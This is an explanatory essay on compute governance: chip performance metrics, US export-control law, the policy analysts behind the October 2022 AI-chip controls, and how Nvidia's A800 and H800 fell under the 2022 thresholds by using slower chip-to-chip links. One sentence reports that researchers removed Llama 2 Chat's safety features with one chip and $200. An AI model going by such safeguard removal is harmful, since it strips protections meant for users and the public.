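# Compute governance as joint work by hardware experts and policy analysts

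## What chip engineers measure and what trade law controls

Compute governance means steering the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it depends on. "Compute" covers both the chips and the processing work they do when a developer builds or runs an AI model. Governments have done this by building public supercomputers, subsidising computing time for universities, restricting the sale of advanced chips to rival countries and requiring companies to report very large computing projects. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chip sales abroad by writing and enforcing export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

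A rule on chips combines a limit from engineering, such as a number of operations per second, with a duty from trade law, which is defined in terms such as export, licence and knowledge. A mistake in either part can make the rule ineffective. An engineer may propose a limit that no exporter could check before shipping, and a lawyer may choose a unit that no longer reflects what chips are good at. For each rule, it is therefore useful to ask whether a technical fact changed its design, at what point, and who supplied that fact.

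### Counting the work

AI developers use compute in two phases. During training, a computer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. During inference, the finished model turns an input into an output, such as a chatbot's reply. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but a model may run inference a great many times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they indicate the general pattern but may not match present shares.

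The unit for both phases is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a format that can represent fractions and very large or very small values. Engineers use FLOP to count the total work done in training. They use a rate, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), for chips and for clusters, which are groups of chips that work as a single system. The two are easy to confuse because the industry often writes the rate as "FLOPS" and the count as "FLOPs".

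Chip makers also advertise speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm (2024), a chip maker, counts additions, multiplications and similar steps as operations. The core step in AI work, the multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations.

Sastry and colleagues supply the figures for a worked example. An outside estimate puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a peak rate of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the authors assume that it sustains 30% of that peak in practice. The time that a single chip would need is then:

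2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.30) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,100 years

If 10,000 chips share the work without further loss, they finish in about 78 days. At the paper's rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the work costs roughly $100 million regardless of how many chips share it. Large training runs need thousands of linked chips to finish in a practical amount of time, and when chips work together, other measures matter besides their speed.

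### Precision and bandwidth

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits (0s and 1s), and engineers call that quantity the precision or bit length. Scientific simulations commonly use 64 bits. AI training can use fewer, and chips process shorter numbers faster. Sastry and colleagues prefer the plain term "operations per second" because developers increasingly train at lower precision.

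A speed figure therefore means little without a bit length. In October 2022 BIS set a limit for supercomputers of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ operations per second, with 64-bit numbers. Kendler (2022), then the agency's assistant secretary for export administration, told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the limit for a single AI chip was 300 TOPS with 16-bit numbers.

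Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its own memory. The arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them, and large memories are slow. In lecture slides on chip design, Sze and Emer add that large memories use a lot of energy and recommend small local buffers to reduce traffic to them. Memory bandwidth matters especially for inference.

Interconnect bandwidth is how fast chips exchange data with each other. In a training run across thousands of chips, each chip does a share of the work and must pass on its results, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. BIS's 2022 limit therefore applied only to chips that could also exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes per second.

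In *How to Evaluate Deep Neural Network Processors*, Sze, Chen and colleagues (2020) warned other engineers against judging a chip by its operations per second per watt alone. They were writing about design, but their warning also applies to any legal limit that rests on one specification.

### Total processing performance

US export controls now measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP): its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

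990 × 16 = 15,840

Multiplying speed by bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. If a chip performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, both rates give the same TPP, and the manufacturer gains nothing by choosing which one to quote. On this scale, BIS's 2022 speed limit of 300 TOPS at 16 bits is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure.

The calculation uses the chip's "dense" rate. Some chips can skip zeros in a model's numbers, and their makers may advertise the higher "sparse" rate that results. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) describes the dense figure as the hardware's true performance and notes that sparsity tends to make models less accurate. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in how its rivals advertise, but the distinction matters to regulators because using a sparse rate twice as high as the dense one would double a chip's TPP without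 any change to the chip.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips, such as those in a data centre, is the sum of their individual values, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-information site, a company applying to export advanced AI chips must state the aggregate TPP of each item and attach a purchase order. BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. Since 2023 the agency has also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area.

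### What the law treats as an export

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave controls on dual-use goods a permanent statutory basis. The act also lets Commerce Department officials work abroad, where they can check a buyer before granting a licence and verify afterwards that the goods went where the exporter said.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the portion of the EAR on their scope, distinguishes three kinds of movement:

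- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

Suppose an American company ships a server full of AI chips to a distributor in Europe, which sends it on to a university in Asia. The company has exported the server and the distributor has re-exported it. If the university later lets a weapons laboratory take over the server, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server never leaves its rack. Sharing information within the United States can also count as an export. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip technology to a foreign colleague there has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

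The EAR apply to everything located in the United States and to US-origin goods anywhere. That would leave a large gap for AI chips, since TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones. BIS closes the gap with foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories make with specified US technology or software. Kendler confirmed that the 2022 rule used this approach for chips, including Chinese-designed ones.

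Many goods that fall under the EAR need no licence. Items that fall under the EAR but do not appear on the control list carry the label EAR99.

### Lists, licences and knowledge

The Commerce Control List sorts goods into ten categories, each divided into five groups, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the EAR's list of definitions. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment, assemblies and components, and the remaining digits identify the entry. A computer that contains such a chip falls under 4A090 because computers are category 4.

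Entries of this kind depend on engineering terms, some of which are imprecise. Manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking after a length in nanometres, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the name no longer corresponds to the size of any physical feature. Examining a chip under a microscope therefore could not settle whether it was a "16/14 nanometre" product. To address this, BIS ties the term to a figure in a 2016 industry document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. It also offers an alternative test based on the shape of the transistors.

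A licence is BIS's authorisation for an export or another regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its conditions. BIS reviews licence applications under published policies. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse the application unless the applicant gives them reason not to. In October 2022 Kendler announced case-by-case review for facilities belonging to companies from the United States and allied countries, and a presumption of denial for all other applications under the new controls.

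A licence requirement can depend on the product or on its intended use. Under an item-based control, a chip above the limit needs a licence for a given destination whoever the buyer is, so the exporter can check the chip's specifications to see whether the control applies. Under an end-use control, a product that would otherwise need no licence may need one because of what the customer will do with it. BIS's supercomputer control is of this kind. Its definition of a supercomputer includes the machine's physical volume, so applying it requires facts about the customer's premises. When exporters asked how much they had to find out, Kendler replied that if public information showed a customer working at the relevant speed but didn't give the floor space, the exporter should ask BIS for guidance.

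End-use controls usually depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR define "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them, so a seller does not protect itself by declining to ask. A 90% chance that a part will end up in a supercomputer can therefore count as knowledge, even though an engineer would call it uncertain. The 2022 control on chip factories went further. As Kendler described it, the control applied both when an exporter knew that a Chinese factory produced advanced chips and when the exporter did not know how advanced the factory's chips were.

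BIS can also act without publishing a general rule, by notifying a specific company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for certain goods. A questioner at Kendler's briefing said that Nvidia and AMD had publicly reported receiving such letters some weeks earlier. Kendler declined to comment on specific letters.

### When outsiders can object

In ordinary US rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, reads the public's comments and then issues a final rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses an interim final rule instead, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS put one such rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on public display on 7 October, and some of its controls on chipmaking equipment took effect the same day. The chip limits took effect on 21 October, and the comment period ran until 12 December.

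Engineers outside government could therefore formally object only once the rule already bound their employers. This order keeps buyers from stocking up during a long notice period, but it also means that outside technical criticism tends to shape the next version of a rule more than the current one. In this case, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responded a year later to comments on the first rule and replaced the original control paragraph of 3A090 with simplified paragraphs.

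Kendler's briefing suggests that the informal channel was limited. Exporters had sent in more than 100 questions. One was whether BIS had a technical contact who could clarify the new terms, and the answer was to submit a comment or write to the email address in the rule. Another was what definition of AI the agency had used. Kendler replied that it had used none, because the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters.

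### Why govern compute at all

That reply reflects a wider argument for regulating hardware, made by Sastry and eighteen coauthors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They begin with the importance of compute to the most capable models. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, and using more of it has reliably improved performance. They then argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies can produce it.

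**Detectability.** Large clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. According to the paper, an owner could still build underground or inside another industrial plant. A bigger problem is that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and satellite images don't show whether the machines inside are training a model. Sites will also be harder to spot if developers learn to spread training over many smaller ones.

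Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can refuse others the use of it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's. Published data and algorithms have neither property. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Buyers get around chip controls by smuggling chips, buying ones that fall below the limit, or renting computing time. Restricting access to chips is also less effective once a model has been trained, because others can run and modify it on modest hardware. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one chip and $200.

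**Quantifiability.** Chips can be counted and have published specifications. The paper's summary claims that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is truer of hardware than of the work done on it. The worked example above depends on the assumption that the H100 reaches 30% of its peak, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised. The amount of compute used also does not prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, outperformed people at its task after fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance.

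**Supply chain concentration.** In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract-manufacturing market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia's share of data-centre chip design was above 90%. This concentration supports the rest of the argument, because a regulator can count and withhold products far more easily when only a handful of firms make them. Controls can also erode this concentration. The authors warn that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain. They report that Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip raised this worry, and they include the reply that China was seeking independence long before 2022.

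The case is therefore strongest for a small number of very large, general-purpose models, and the authors confine it to industrial-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. They disagree about which policies would be desirable, but they recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control, because a limit can become outdated while the law stays the same.

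### A formula that fell behind

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had met that problem long before AI chips. Until 2006 it rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. According to BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the government replaced it because a group that included the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce had concluded that it no longer kept pace with computer architecture. The old formula gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors and to vector machines, specialised computers that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and that mattered more for national security.

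The replacement, adjusted peak performance, is still in the EAR. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, whereas the old formula also included operations on shorter numbers. This made sense for scientific supercomputers, but AI chips do most of their useful work at 16 bits or fewer, which adjusted peak performance does not count. To set limits on AI chips in 2022, BIS needed a measure that included shorter numbers again.

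## How hardware knowledge entered AI policy, 2018 to 2022

Most of the analysts who first argued for limits on AI chips worked outside government. In 2018 they made the general claim that hardware matters, and by 2021 they were publishing detailed proposals that named machines, countries and legal powers. Several then took posts in the Biden administration, which announced its chip controls in October 2022.

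### The first papers

In the 2010s, policy papers on AI usually mentioned faster computers as one cause of recent progress and then turned to other subjects. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, criticised a 2016 White House report for doing this. He argued that a chip's design also affects what developers can do with it and who controls the technology. Graphics processing units (GPUs), for example, spread a calculation over many cores that work at the same time. Engineers built them for images, but the design also suits neural networks, the models behind most modern AI. More specialised chips are faster at their own task but harder to adapt to a new one.

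Hwang also observed that compute can replace data. A developer who lacks recordings of real robots can train a model in a simulation, and a game-playing system can learn by playing against itself. Both methods make hardware more important, and few companies supplied it. Nvidia had about 73% of the GPU market in late 2017, and TSMC had 59% of contract chip manufacturing in 2016.

Hwang concluded from this concentration that hardware is easier to govern than software or data, a conclusion that Sastry and colleagues later set out in detail. He named export controls, trade policy, subsidies for domestic chipmakers and technical standards as possible tools, but did not propose a specific control. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute, and fear of losing access to chips would encourage research into them.

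Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put a number on the growth in demand. Its researchers estimated the operations used to train well-known models in two ways. Where they knew enough about a model's structure, they counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the second method gives:

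2 × (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The direct count gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so the two methods agree closely in this case. Elsewhere OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. The outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 40 million times the AlexNet figure.

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI cited this trend in recommending that governments consider more funding for academic AI research and that work on safety and malicious use start early, but it did not ask for export controls.

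The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. Over the longer period that Sastry and colleagues covered, compute doubled about every six months. The difference matters to anyone who bases a legal limit on a trend, because five-year forecasts from the two rates differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI had cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue.

### Finding a part of the supply chain to control

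From 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, worked on which products a government should restrict and under which legal powers, which neither paper covered. Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote several of CSET's main papers on chips. According to his CSET biographical page, *Saif M. Khan*, he has two degrees in physics and one in law, and had worked for a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, including at Hewlett-Packard, where he supported software businesses with machine-learning portfolios.

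Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, started with the machines that make chips. Photolithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML made the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than $100 million per machine. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon were the only makers of the next most advanced type, immersion machines. Khan estimated that China's factories would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre generation at best if they lost access to advanced photolithography and certain other American and Japanese tools. Leading AI chips typically came from the 16-nanometre generation or newer.

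Khan therefore saw a case for coordinated controls by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, though he left fully weighing the costs and benefits to later work. An endnote explained that the US control list already included advanced photolithography machines, but officials often granted licences to export them. A presumption of denial could stop the sales that listing alone had not. On costs, Khan noted that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earned 30% of its revenue in China, and that earlier US controls on satellites had led companies to move operations abroad.

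Khan and Flynn (2020) added an economic motive for equipment controls in a paper for the Brookings Institution, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, presenting the controls as a way to counter Chinese subsidies.

CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in the same year, made the case for treating AI chips as a strategic product. Khan and Mann shared Hwang's view that hardware was a better target for control than software or data, and they explained why a country could not easily substitute older or less specialised chips. A specialised AI chip can be a thousand times as efficient at AI work as a general-purpose processor, a gap equal to 26 years of ordinary improvement in processors. Even using older AI chips would raise total costs at least tenfold, mainly because they use more energy. This argument is about cost, so it has less force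 against a state willing to pay several times the market price for a few important projects.

In an October 2020 paper for CSET, Khan compared types of chip with the legal controls on each. He found that the rules on sales to the Chinese military covered many types, including general-purpose processors and custom AI chips, but probably not GPUs, which developers used most often for training. Finding that gap required knowledge of both the control list and how developers train models.

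### A plan with technical conditions

Khan published two companion papers in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* summarised where the United States and its allies had the greatest leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* set out a policy plan, whose first aim was to stop China from building advanced chip factories. Without them, China would remain dependent on imports, and allied governments could decide which Chinese buyers should receive advanced chips.

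The plan compared four possible limits, each defined by a generation of chipmaking in nanometres (nm):

| Generations under control | Tools that matter most | Cost of using chips outside the limit, compared with 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment market within the limit, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion lithography, predominantly | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion lithography, necessarily | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
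| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | EUV lithography | Less than 2 times | None |

A limit at 45 nm would impose the largest cost penalty on China, but Chinese factories already had substantial capacity at that level, and foreign toolmakers would lose the most business. With a limit at 5 nm, the toolmakers would lose almost nothing, but China would also lose very little. Khan expected a limit at 28 or 16 nm to stay effective longer than one at 45 nm.

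The physics of each tool also affected the legal form of the control. A lithography machine is used for a narrow range of chip generations, so a government can control it by its specifications. Some etching and inspection tools work across many generations. For these, Khan suggested that officials refuse a licence if the receiving factory made chips at 16 nm or below and grant one otherwise. He thought the tools were unlikely to be diverted to another factory because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install.

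He was more cautious about AI chips themselves. He wanted sellers to report the buyers, types and quantities of chips sold, and cloud companies to check customers who made very large purchases. Governments could then block military users, human-rights violators and developers who used AI unsafely. He thought ordinary commercial sales to China should continue. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the industry. In his view, a broad ban could do severe and irreparable harm to American chip companies.

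### From the think tank to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) is the fullest account of what followed. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many anonymously. Jason Matheny led CSET when Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan co-wrote reports there in favour of tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. All four joined the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also joined. The commission, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China in 2021.

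The group spread across the National Security Council and the White House science office. According to The Wire China, members received instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as Biden's transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. The plan later grew to include AI chips, and Biden had approved it by early 2022.

Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Much of his work was organisational, because the controls needed the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the team kept to the existing law but "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

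Khan went to the White House as the council's director for technology and national security, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland where he was also a visiting professor. He was also counsellor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department wrote the rules, and her principal adviser on AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile from IFP, the think tank he joined afterwards. There was also a formal route from CSET to government. Emily Weinstein, a specialist in Chinese technology, was a Commerce Department Fellow at CSET, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*.

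A memo can recommend a limit based on current facts, but its author is not there when those facts change. Khan's 2021 plan included a fallback in case the Netherlands refused to join. But by 2022, talks with the Dutch and Japanese were moving slowly and Nvidia was close to full production of the H100. Someone had to decide whether limiting a different set of tools would still work and whether existing rules could cover them. An official trained in both hardware and policy can also question a company's claims directly. If a toolmaker objects that a limit is unworkable, the official can ask whether the problem is the machine, the legal wording or the lost sales.

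Khan made a similar argument. China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage* quotes him as wanting policymakers to understand export regulations, technologies and supply chains in depth, so that controls meet their purpose with fewer side effects. His effect on the 2022 rule is harder to establish. The Wire China describes the group's work collectively, and the claim that his training shaped any particular clause is an inference from his papers and posts.

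### Which ideas reached the October 2022 controls

The link between the analysts themselves and the policy is well documented. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the national commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Similarities between particular sentences in the papers and particular clauses in the rule are weaker evidence, because officials could have taken the same idea from elsewhere.

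Several features of the October 2022 controls resemble Khan's plan. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and it tied some licences to what the receiving factory produced. The presumption of denial that Kendler announced matches Khan's licensing proposal, and the milder review for American and allied facilities resembles the conditional exemption he suggested for them. The 16/14-nanometre category matches one of his four limits.

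The idea of using the foreign direct product rule came from the government rather than from analysts. In 2019 the first Trump administration placed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need licences to receive American technology. Allen recalled that companies continued to supply Huawei by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports. In 2020 the administration used the rule to reach chips that TSMC made for Huawei in Taiwan. The following year, Khan cited TSMC's compliance as evidence that the method worked and recommended using it more widely. McGuire gave The Wire China the same order of events, saying that the analysts saw a weak point in China's supply chain and the Huawei case showed that the legal tools existed.

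The administration departed from the plan on two major points. First, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes restrictions that blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, even to ordinary commercial buyers. Khan had warned against such broad controls. Second, Khan wanted allied governments to act together, but the United States went first. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, explained that month that Washington was "willing to go this alone as a down payment" while talks continued. Khan had argued in 2021 that American controls on American tools would encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. By the end of January 2023, both countries had agreed to follow.

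Military competition was another motive, and it affected the timing. Sullivan told The Wire China that the most advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. In September 2022 he had said publicly that being a couple of generations ahead of China in such technologies was no longer enough. A month earlier, China had held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said the exercises made the need to act quickly clearer, though the controls were not a response to them. The approaching release of the H100 also gave officials a commercial deadline.

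Biden wanted the controls to be narrow and told his staff to "use a scalpel", but he also told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. Officials could cite him in support of either a tight limit or a loose one. In 2023, the White House and the Commerce Department disagreed for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could still sell to China. According to a person who spoke to The Wire China, Commerce proposed to allow a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the first rule. The White House and the departments of Defense, Energy and State rejected the proposal. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo supported other tightening, including wider geographic coverage, so the dispute was mainly about where to set the performance limit.

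## The chip performance limits of 2022 and their revision in 2023

Under BIS's October 2022 limit, an AI chip needed a licence for export to China only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks, Chinese server makers were advertising a new Nvidia chip that met the performance condition but not the one on data exchange. A year later, BIS dropped the data exchange condition and introduced a limit on performance density.

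### Why the 2022 rule had two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s transfer rate. Exporters had to add up the traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so 300 GB/s in and 300 GB/s out reached the limit. Traffic between the chip and its volatile memory, the working memory it uses while running, did not count.

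The rule had separate calculations of processing performance for ordinary digital processors, for simpler digital units such as those that only multiply and accumulate, for analogue chips, and for chips that combine these types. For analogue chips, BIS multiplied the operations per second by eight. For a GPU, the result was nearly the same as the later total processing performance (TPP). Exporters had to use the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so they could classify a chip without testing it.

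Both conditions predate the October rule. In a report on the letter that the US government sent Nvidia on 26 August 2022, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company as saying that it now needed a licence for chips with "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance" roughly equivalent to the A100's. The A100 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100. Nvidia lists it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives:

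312 × 16 = 4,992

In October 2022, BIS set the limit on processing performance about 4% below the A100's figure and the limit on data exchange at 600 GB/s, the speed of the A100's links.

The engineering reason for the second condition is that slow links leave chips idle while they combine their results at each step of training. A fast chip with slow links can be useful on its own, for example to draw images or run a small model, but thousands of them make an inefficient training cluster. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said that all the major chip companies had or were developing their own chip-to-chip links for building clusters.

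Requiring both conditions also kept the rule narrow. If either condition had been enough, licences would have been needed for many network switch chips, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic, and for many graphics cards, which do a lot of arithmetic but often lack fast links to other chips. Kendler told exporters that BIS had aimed only at the chips, equipment and activities of greatest concern, to limit the effect on ordinary trade. BIS later confirmed, in reply to a comment, that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

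Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, a manufacturer could take a chip outside it by reducing either figure, and would naturally reduce the one its customers would miss least. BIS had in effect assumed that a chip with links slower than 600 GB/s would be of little use for training large models. Whether that was true depended on how much slower the links were and how much of the training time was spent sending data over them.

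### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia offered China a new chip, the A800, with slower chip-to-chip links than the A100. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters in early November that two major Chinese server makers were offering the A800. A Chinese distributor's specifications listed its chip-to-chip rate as 400 GB/s, down from 600 GB/s for the A100. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were the same or virtually unchanged.

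Nvidia then did the same with the H100. Fortune (2023) reported that the resulting chip, the H800, also had a data rate below the 600 GB/s limit. Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used H800s, later reported a rate of 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100.

| Chip | Processing performance (limit: 4,800) | Chip-to-chip rate (limit: 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 chip limit? |
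|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 GB/s | No |

The H800 is a clearer example of the rule's weakness than the A800. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the A100 but not the much faster H800, whose processing performance was more than three times the limit.

In Lee's article, Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800 "a repackaged A100" that Nvidia had apparently designed to avoid the restrictions. But he also thought the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. A year later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that manufacturers had been able to keep "near identical performance in actual AI applications".

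A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that on an A100 a fraction *f* of each training step goes to exchanging data over these links, and that the chip cannot calculate at the same time. Reducing the rate from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the exchange take 1.5 times as long, so the length of the whole step becomes:

(1 − *f*) + 1.5 × *f* = 1 + 0.5 × *f*

If a chip's links are a third slower, a training step takes 5% longer when data exchange makes up 10% of the step, and 20% longer when it makes up 40%. For the H800, whose link rate was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, the increases are 12.5% and 50%. Engineers can reduce the loss by having the chip calculate while data is moving and by dividing the model in ways that need less exchange. A chip with links a third slower is therefore usually much less than a third slower at training. The loss depends on the model and on the skill of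 the people training it, and an exporter cannot determine either from the chip's published specifications.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The last phrase refers to the wording of the regulation, which also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

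Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to move quickly, having warned that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter. It also already knew from the August letter which two figures mattered. The spokesperson said the A800 went into production in the third quarter. If that meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS published its rule. If it meant Nvidia's financial quarter, which ended in October, production began at most about two months after the letter.

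Nvidia's legal argument is hard to fault. A numerical limit is meant to let a company know in advance what it may sell, so if the A800 defeated the purpose of the rule, the remedy was to change the rule. CSET, in an analysis of the 2023 revision, describes Nvidia and other designers as having "legally developed" chips below the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted the general point when a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls less necessary. It replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

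### Who identified the problem

Lee's report and Lam's comments appeared about a month after BIS released the 2022 rule, with more than a month left in the public comment period. BIS had also invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for advanced chips.

The published record suggests that the comments did not answer that question. BIS received 43 relevant comments, which it sorted into 78 topics, and none of its summaries mentions a chip with slower links. The summary on the transfer rate covers a request to explain more clearly how to calculate it. One commenter predicted that China would feel growing pressure to explore "all viable paths" to remain at the frontier of AI, but this was a general warning. Companies that were selling modified chips, or hoping to, had little reason to draw attention to them.

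In October 2023, BIS said it had continued to study the controls after they took effect, using press and other public reporting, the comments, and information from the intelligence community. It had learned that certain chips the rule did not cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. BIS did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but CSET makes the connection, noting that BIS removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its China chips around. A week after the revision came out, Patel and colleagues likewise attributed the problem to the word "and".

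Outside engineers had more influence on how to calculate a chip's performance. Commenters complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operations", a term the industry uses inconsistently. Another pointed out that a programmable chip has no fixed calculating ability until someone programs it, so its theoretical performance is difficult to state. BIS worked on these questions with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, through which industry advises the agency. They considered a manual for exporters but decided to simplify the rule's text instead. The 2023 revision replaced the four calculations with one, TPP, and defined it in more detail.

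BIS says that it also consulted its advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but that national security required it to act quickly. It does not say whether any committee member warned that a manufacturer could get around the rule by slowing the links. Public sources therefore show that technical advisers improved how processing performance was measured, but not who first told the agency that its condition on link speed had failed.

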